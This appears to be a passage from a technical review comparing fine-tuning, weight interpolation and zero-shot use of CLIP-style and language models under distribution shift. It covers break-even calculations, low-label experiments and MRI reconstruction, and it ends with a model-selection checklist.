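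The paper's summary obscures this loss. It reports that GRACE maintained 57.0% accuracy under shift with the smaller ViT-B/32, compared with 57.4% for the zero-shot model. But that figure is an average over three shifted ImageNet sets and eight other classification tasks, and it excludes ImageNet-A. Accuracy fell from 32.7% to 20.0% on ImageNet-A and from 68.8% to 58.5% on ImageNet-R.

The ViT-B/32 experiments also used a weak version of WiSE-FT, whose weights had moved by 8% of the length of the pretrained weights, compared with 38% for plain fine-tuning. If both sets of weights came from the same fine-tuned model, α was only about 0.2, which would explain the low ImageNet accuracy of 70.2%. Kim and colleagues report 76.6% with α = 0.5, and their WiSE-FT model beats GRACE on ImageNet and all four shifted sets. GRACE's weights had moved by 9%, so staying close to the pretrained weights is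 not enough to preserve accuracy under shift.

### Comparing the methods on one model

The table compares the methods on ViT-B/16, using the main results from each method's own paper. The first three rows come from Kim and colleagues, and the two rows for the distance penalty come from Goyal and colleagues. The averages without ObjectNet, which allow the table to include CAR-FT and GRACE, are calculated from published scores. For FLYP, those scores come from Kim and colleagues.

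| Method | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets | Average without ObjectNet | Weight interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 58.4% | 59.5% | No |
| Plain fine-tuning | 80.7% | 52.8% | 53.7% | No |
| Plain fine-tuning, α = 0.5 (WiSE-FT) | 81.7% | 63.0% | 64.4% | Yes |
| Distance penalty | 81.6% | 57.9% | – | No |
| Distance penalty, interpolated | 82.2% | 58.9% | – | Yes |
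| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.2% | 60.5% | No |
| FLYP, interpolated | 82.9% | 63.2% | 63.7% | Yes |
| CAR-FT | 83.3% | – | 63.0% | No |
| DiVE | 82.5% | 63.2% | 64.7% | No |
| DiVE, interpolated | 82.6% | 63.5% | – | Yes |
| R-Adapter | 82.0% | 64.8% | 66.0% | Yes, built in |
| GRACE | 82.3% | – | 55.1% | No |

No method clearly beats plain fine-tuning with interpolation on accuracy under shift. R-Adapter has the largest advantage, at 1.8 points. FLYP with interpolation and DiVE are within about half a point of plain fine-tuning with interpolation under shift, and score roughly a point higher on ImageNet. Without interpolation, CAR-FT has the highest ImageNet accuracy, and DiVE has the highest accuracy under shift among the methods with a five-set average.

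All the fine-tuned models also lose most of the zero-shot model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Relative to the baseline trend used earlier for that test set, effective robustness is +6.5 points for the zero-shot model, +2.3 for R-Adapter and +1.9 for both DiVE and WiSE-FT.

### How reliable the differences are

ImageNet results vary little between runs. Goyal and colleagues' 95% intervals over five runs were about ±0.1 points, and DiVE's average accuracy under shift had a standard deviation of 0.1 points over three runs. Results vary more between research teams. For plain fine-tuning of ViT-B/16, average accuracy under shift is 52.8% in Kim and colleagues' table, 53.8% in Wortsman and colleagues' and 54.8% in Goyal and colleagues'. This two-point range is larger than R-Adapter's advantage over WiSE-FT, so small differences between results from separate papers are weak evidence that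 one method is better.

The choice of α also affects the comparison. Goyal and colleagues chose the value with the best reference validation accuracy for every method, and FLYP then beat plain fine-tuning by 1.9 points under shift. Plain fine-tuning averaged 61.3% under that rule, but it averages 63.0% at α = 0.5. Their plot of all the values of α is stronger evidence, because FLYP had higher shifted accuracy at any given ImageNet accuracy. However, FLYP did less well in the DiVE paper's own run. With interpolation, it reached 82.5% on ImageNet and 62.3% under shift, close to the 82.1% and 62.6% that Wortsman and colleagues got from plain fine-tuning at α = 0.55.

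R-Adapter gains 5.3 points over WiSE-FT on ImageNet-A and 2.4 on ObjectNet, but less than one point on each of the other three shifted test sets. For the larger ViT-L/14, Kim and colleagues report an average of 78.9% across the shifted sets, two points above WiSE-FT. However, the five scores in their table average 77.9%, which reduces the gain to about one point.

Accuracy under shift also seems to have guided the choice of some of R-Adapter's settings. Kim and colleagues show results for several margins and several rates of switching adapters off. In both cases, the setting they adopted did better under shift than another that had slightly higher ImageNet accuracy. The effect is at most half a point per setting. More broadly, researchers have developed all these methods with the same few ImageNet shifts in mind, so later methods may suit those test sets particularly well.

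Results on other datasets are less decisive. In FMoW's worst region, FLYP scored 41.3% (95% interval ±0.8 points), training the head first scored 40.4% (±1.0), and DiVE scored 42.3%. On iWildCam under shift, DiVE scored 37.2% and FLYP with interpolation scored 37.1%.

It is also unclear which model DiVE started from. The paper names a CLIP model pretrained on LAION-400M, but its zero-shot scores on ImageNet and four of the shifted sets match those of OpenAI's CLIP to within 0.1 points. Several of its baseline scores for iWildCam and FMoW are identical to those Goyal and colleagues obtained with OpenAI's model. If DiVE started from different pretrained weights than these baselines, the comparisons do not isolate the effect of the training method.

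Reported results conflict most on how ImageNet fine-tuning affects accuracy on other tasks. In the DiVE experiments, plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy on Flowers, a dataset of flower species, from 71.0% to 16.0%. Chopra and colleagues report an increase from 67.4% to 75.6% for the same architecture. The two papers' results for car models and satellite images conflict in the same way. Differences in training settings or in the treatment of the text-built classifier might explain this. DiVE's large advantage on other tasks depends on how much damage plain fine-tuning does, which will remain unclear until someone reruns the methods under the same conditions.

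## Choosing a model for a given task

Someone with a zero-shot model and labelled data for a task can use the zero-shot model, its fine-tuned version, or a model that averages the weights of the two. The best choice depends on how accurate each model is on reference and shifted data, and on what share of inputs will be shifted.

### The break-even share

If a share s of the inputs comes from the shifted distribution, a model's overall accuracy is

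(1 − s) · reference accuracy + s · shifted accuracy

For CLIP's ViT-L/14, the reference and shifted accuracies are 76.6% and 73.4% before end-to-end fine-tuning, and 86.2% and 68.6% after it. Fine-tuning therefore gains G = 9.6 points on reference images and loses L = 4.8 points on shifted ones. The two models are equally accurate when (1 − s)G = sL, which gives

s = G / (G + L) = 9.6 / 14.4 = 2/3

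When two thirds of the inputs are shifted, both models classify 74.5% of all inputs correctly. The fine-tuned model is more accurate when the shifted share is smaller, and the zero-shot model is more accurate when it is larger.

The interpolated model with α = 0.5 scores 86.8% on reference images and 76.9% on shifted ones, so it beats both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models whatever the share of shifted images. It would also beat a system that correctly sent every shifted image to the zero-shot model and every reference image to the fine-tuned one, because that system would score only 86.2% and 73.4%.

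The same formula works for any two models when one is better on reference data and the other on shifted data. The table applies it to results from Wortsman and colleagues. The first model in each row is better below the break-even share.

| Models compared | First model's gain on reference data | Its loss on shifted data | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP: fine-tuned end to end, zero-shot | 9.6 | 4.8 | 67% |
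| CLIP: linear probe, zero-shot | 8.6 | 0.8 | 91% |
| CLIP: fine-tuned end to end, linear probe | 1.0 | 4.0 | 20% |
| ALIGN: fine-tuned, interpolated | 1.9 | 3.4 | 36% |
| BASIC-L: interpolated, zero-shot | 2.3 | 0.7 | 77% |

Interpolation at α = 0.5 is therefore not always the best choice. An ALIGN user who expects 20% of images to be shifted would do better with the fine-tuned model. But changing α removes most of the problem. With α = 0.75, the interpolated ALIGN model does better than the fine-tuned one once more than about 11% of images are shifted. With α = 0.2, the interpolated BASIC-L model beats the zero-shot one on both shifted and unshifted images.

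If a mistake on a shifted input is c times as harmful as one on a reference input, the break-even share becomes G / (G + cL). With c = 3, the share at which zero-shot CLIP overtakes the fine-tuned model falls from 67% to 40%.

### What an average over five test sets hides

The 4.8-point loss is an average over five very different test sets, and fine-tuning improves accuracy on one of them.

| Shifted set | Change from fine-tuning (points) | Break-even share |
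|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +6.3 | None: the fine-tuned model is always better |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −3.0 | 76% |
| ObjectNet | −5.8 | 62% |
| ImageNet-R | −9.2 | 51% |
| ImageNet-A | −12.3 | 44% |

These shares are rough because three of the sets cover only some of ImageNet's classes, and an exact calculation would use the gain on those same classes. The shares still differ enough to change the decision. If 90% of a user's shifted images are ordinary photographs like those in ImageNetV2 and 10% are sketches, the fine-tuned model scores 74.9% on them and the zero-shot model 69.5%. A user who relied on the five-set average would have chosen the zero-shot model for shifted images.

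ImageNet-A makes up a fifth of the average, but its photographs were selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and few users have data like that. Without it, the average loss from fine-tuning falls to 2.9 points and the break-even share rises to 77%. An average can also make interpolation look safer than it is. On the video frames of YTBB-Robust, which is not one of the five sets in the average, interpolated CLIP scores 6 points below the zero-shot model.

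### When the zero-shot model starts weak

A model that is rarely right is of no use, even if its effective robustness is high. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested CLIP's ViT-B/16 on iWildCam's wildlife photographs without training it on the task. Its accuracy, averaged across species, was 9.7% on the reference set and 16.8% on images from new cameras. Their baseline trend predicts about 8.4% on the new cameras for a model with that reference accuracy, so its effective robustness was +8.5 points.

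A vision transformer of the same size, pretrained on ImageNet images without labels and then trained on all the labelled iWildCam images, reached about 40% on the new cameras. Compared with this model, zero-shot CLIP had a relative robustness of −23.2 points.

On Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, zero-shot CLIP scored 50.5% on the reference data and 51.6% on images from a new hospital. It lost no accuracy under the shift, but both scores are close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

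In such cases the zero-shot model is not a serious option, and the choice is between the fine-tuned model and an average of the two models' weights. Averaging helped on iWildCam in experiments by Wortsman and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues. When Singh and colleagues trained a probe on CLIP and then fine-tuned the whole model, CLIP was 6.1 points less accurate on new cameras than an ImageNet-pretrained model. When they used WiSE-FT, which averages the weights, it was 4.8 points more accurate.

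Singh and colleagues also report that WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only method that helped on Camelyon17 with every amount of training data, but they used α = 1 there. If α has its usual meaning, that model contained none of the zero-shot weights, so the result supports their way of fine-tuning CLIP but is not evidence about averaging. Another study, mentioned earlier, found that α = 0.5 made results worse on iWildCam. Values close to 1 are therefore worth testing alongside 0.5 for specialised data.

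### When labelled examples are scarce

Singh and colleagues' main question was what happens when a user has only thousands of labelled images. They made three small training sets for each task:

- ImageNet, with 1, 5 or about 13 images per class.
- iWildCam, with 1,370, 12,973 or 25,931 images, or about 1%, 10% and 20% of the full training set. Each species had at least one image.
- Camelyon17, with 3,000, 15,000 or 30,000 images, divided equally between the two classes.

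The pretrained models were compared by freezing each network and training a new classifier on its features. The table shows results for ViT-B/16 networks, averaged over the three training sets. Each cell gives reference accuracy followed by shifted accuracy. DINO and MSN are methods for learning features from unlabelled images, here ImageNet's.

| Model | ImageNet | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
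| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.9% / 57.4% | 9.7% / 16.8% | 50.5% / 51.6% |
| CLIP, new classifier | 50.8% / 27.5% | 23.8% / 19.1% | 84.9% / 77.3% |
| MSN, new classifier | 61.4% / 22.8% | 24.8% / 19.7% | 86.4% / 78.8% |
| DINO, new classifier | 56.7% / 22.0% | 27.4% / 19.8% | 86.9% / 84.3% |

On ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP was far better than every trained classifier, and Singh and colleagues suggest that a user with so few labels may do better to ignore them. This agrees with the earlier finding that a probe on the largest CLIP model needed 16 images per class to match that model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. However, the new classifiers in the table discard the information from CLIP's text encoder. Starting from the text-built classifier and using a small α in WiSE-FT keeps most of that information, and WiSE-FT improved robustness on ImageNet with every amount of training data tested.

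On Camelyon17, a few thousand labels were enough to make training clearly worthwhile. On iWildCam, they raised accuracy by up to 18 points on the reference data but by only 3 points on new cameras. With the full training set, the comparison model reached about 40% on new cameras, so someone who needs a model for them has good reason to collect more labels.

DINO was a better starting point than CLIP for the two specialised tasks, with higher accuracy on both kinds of data. A smaller DINO network did better still on Camelyon17, with 88.1% and 85.1%. No pretrained model was best on all three tasks, so a user with specialised images should compare several.

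A method that improves robustness with a large training set can fail with a small one. On Camelyon17, model soups made from CLIP improved robustness with the full training set, but with 3,000 or 15,000 images they were less accurate at the new hospital than the comparison model.

These experiments probably make training with few labels look somewhat easier than it is. Singh and colleagues tuned their settings on the full validation sets, which for iWildCam meant 7,314 labelled images, over five times as many as in the smallest training set. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, a 2026 study of text classification, cites earlier work showing that large validation sets make results with few labels too optimistic. It also asks how many labels a trained classifier needs to outperform a ready-made model. Users can answer this for their own task by training on 10%, 30%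 and 100% of their labels and testing each classifier on shifted data. If accuracy on the shifted data is still rising at 100%, more labels will probably help.

### Narrowing a model trained on varied data

Fine-tuning can also reduce the robustness of models that have no text encoder and are not classifiers. In *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, Lin and Heckel (2024) studied networks that reconstruct a magnetic resonance image from a quarter of the usual measurements, which shortens the scan. The distribution shifts were changes in the scanner, body part or image type.

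They trained three kinds of network on 13 datasets totaling 413,000 image slices, and tested them on four other datasets. For comparison, they trained the same networks on only the brain or only the knee images from fastMRI, a large public collection. The table shows results for VarNet, the best-performing of the three. The scores are perceptual distances between the reconstruction and the true image, so lower is better.

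| Training data | fastMRI knee | fastMRI brain | CC-359, new view | M4Raw GRE, new image type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastMRI brain only | 0.246 | 0.206 | 0.251 | 0.273 |
| 13 varied datasets | 0.210 | 0.206 | 0.173 | 0.269 |
| The tested dataset itself | 0.209 | 0.206 | 0.161 | 0.219 |

On familiar knee and brain datasets, the network trained on varied data performed about as well as the specialised networks. On side views of the brain from CC-359, it closed most of the gap to a network trained on those views. On M4Raw GRE, which has brain scans from a scanner with a much weaker magnet, it closed almost none of the corresponding gap. Its training data included other views from CC-359 and other types of image from M4Raw, so the view or type of image was new to it, but the scanner was not.

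Lin and Heckel then fine-tuned the broadly trained networks on each of the four new datasets separately. Each fine-tuned network improved on its own dataset but got worse on all the others. A hospital usually knows the scanner, view and type of each image, so it could use a fine-tuned copy for the matching images and the original network for the rest. Lin and Heckel did not test whether averaging the weights would avoid the need for two networks.

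Long training can have a similar effect even without a separate fine-tuning stage. When Lin and Heckel trained a network on one type of brain image, its reconstructions of brains and knees both improved for about 15 passes through the data. During the remaining 45 passes, the brain reconstructions improved slightly while the knee reconstructions got much worse. Lin and Heckel therefore recommend stopping when gains on the reference data become marginal, which requires no shifted data. They stopped two of their three large networks after 24 of 40 passes. Stopping early is a precaution against a harm that does not always occur, since long training on knee images did not worsen the reconstruction of brains.

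### Evidence from language models

The pattern from image classification also appeared in question answering. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models. The reference dataset was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The 15 shifted datasets used other sources, such as Reddit, newspaper articles, product reviews and medical papers. They scored each answer by F1, which measures its word overlap with the correct answer.

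Models that answered zero-shot were well above the trend of the fully fine-tuned models, and so were models that used in-context learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples but the weights do not change. As the number of examples used to fine-tune GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo increased from 16 to 1,024, performance on SQuAD rose and average effective robustness fell.

Robustness also depended on how the models were fine-tuned. Models that learned to write out the answer, which is closer to their pretraining task, kept more robustness than models given a new layer to mark where the answer begins and ends in the text. Training only a small share of the weights made no noticeable difference, and neither did two methods designed to improve robustness.

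Although the prompted models had higher effective robustness, the best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model and about the same on the shifted datasets. In the break-even formula, G is above 10 and L is close to zero, so the fine-tuned model is at least as good for almost any share of shifted questions. SearchQA, which consists of quiz questions with text from web searches, was an exception in that only the largest prompted models had any extra robustness on it.

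These models are now several generations old, and the newer evidence is thinner. Some studies adapt the same model in two ways, which is the fairest comparison, but they disagree:

- Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Models could generalise more flexibly from the prompt, with some exceptions. The tests required new inferences from the information, which is different from a change in the source of the data.
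- *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages with known grammars. Fine-tuning was better on strings like those in training, and the two methods were equally good on shifted ones. Fine-tuning therefore had a benefit and no cost.
- *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers. It recommends using a large model zero-shot over fine-tuning on data from another domain. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model improved its grading of qualities such as conciseness and readability, but its grading of most others got worse.
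- *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) points the other way. The accuracy of prompted models depended on the format of the prompt, and fine-tuning removed this difference. But the task was always to classify film reviews, and only the wording of the prompt changed.

*Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) tested the robustness of anxiety detection by deleting diagnostic words from social media posts. The F1 score fell from 0.831 to 0.702 for MentalBERT, a small fine-tuned model, and from 0.806 to 0.720 for zero-shot GPT-5.6-luna. The fine-tuned model had relied more on the deleted words. This shift is synthetic, though, and results on synthetic image shifts have been poor predictors of results on natural ones.

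Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied natural shifts in real questions that people had sent to chatbots. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on questions from one period, group of users or region, and tested them on questions from another. Another language model compared their answers with those of models fine-tuned on data from the new setting. The models with mismatched training data lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the group of users changed. A model can lose most comparisons by small margins, so these figures do not measure how much worse the answers were. The study did not include prompted models, so it shows that fine-tuning data can be a poor match for later users, but not that prompting would have worked better.

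Most other recent comparisons test models on the same kind of data that the fine-tuned ones trained on. They help estimate G but not L, and G varies widely between tasks:

- For political events, *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) found that the best zero-shot model scored 65.9% and the weakest fine-tuned one 72.9%.
- For emotions in several languages, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) puts the three leading zero-shot systems between 0 and 2.6 points below fine-tuning on average, with large differences in both directions on individual datasets.
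- For South Slavic languages, *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that most zero-shot models matched or beat a fine-tuned one on sentiment. Fine-tuned models beat most of them on genre and topic, where the correct label depends on specific guidelines.

These studies often compare a very large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one, so size and pretraining may explain any difference in robustness as much as the method does. If the two models score about the same on reference data, the question-answering results are a modest reason to prefer the prompted one when shifts are likely. Averaging weights is usually not an option for commercial language models, because their developers do not release the weights.

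### A checklist

1. List where the inputs will come from and estimate the share of each source. Note which mistakes would be most costly.

2. Set aside a reference test set, then label a random sample of inputs from the real setting, such as the new hospital, camera or group of users. Do not select inputs because they look unusual or because a model gets them wrong, since this would repeat the problem with ImageNet-A. With 400 images, an accuracy near 75% has a margin of error of about 4 points, and with 1,000 images about 3. Label extra examples from rare or important groups and score them separately.

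3. Test the zero-shot model on both sets before training anything. If it is close to chance, try better class descriptions and other pretrained models, and expect to need fine-tuning.

4. Fine-tune from the text-built classifier, try several learning rates and save checkpoints. With few labels, train only the last layer at first.

5. Test α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 on both sets, which requires no further training. Add 0.05 if labels are scarce and 0.95 if the zero-shot model is weak. Choose α on one half of the shifted sample and report accuracy on the other half.

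6. If no shifted labels are available, start with α = 0.5. If that costs too much reference accuracy, use the smallest α that stays within half a point of the best reference accuracy.

7. Calculate each model's overall accuracy for the lowest and highest plausible share of shifted inputs. If one model is best at both, choose it. If not, get a better estimate of the share before deciding. Use effective robustness to understand the result, not to choose the model.

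8. Look for signs of trouble in the results for different α. If accuracy in the middle falls below a straight line between the two original models, the weights do not average well, so try a lower learning rate or average the models' scores. If shifted accuracy is highest at α = 0, fine-tuning does not help on these inputs. If it is highest at α = 1, the zero-shot weights do not help. If the average rises while accuracy falls for an important group, that group may need a different model.

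9. After deployment, label a small random sample at regular intervals. Reconsider the choice if accuracy falls below the expected range or if the share of shifted inputs crosses the break-even point. A rise in disagreement between the deployed model and the zero-shot one is a reason to label more inputs sooner. Disagreement alone cannot show which model is right, and methods that estimate accuracy without labels depend on a trend that may not hold for the new data.
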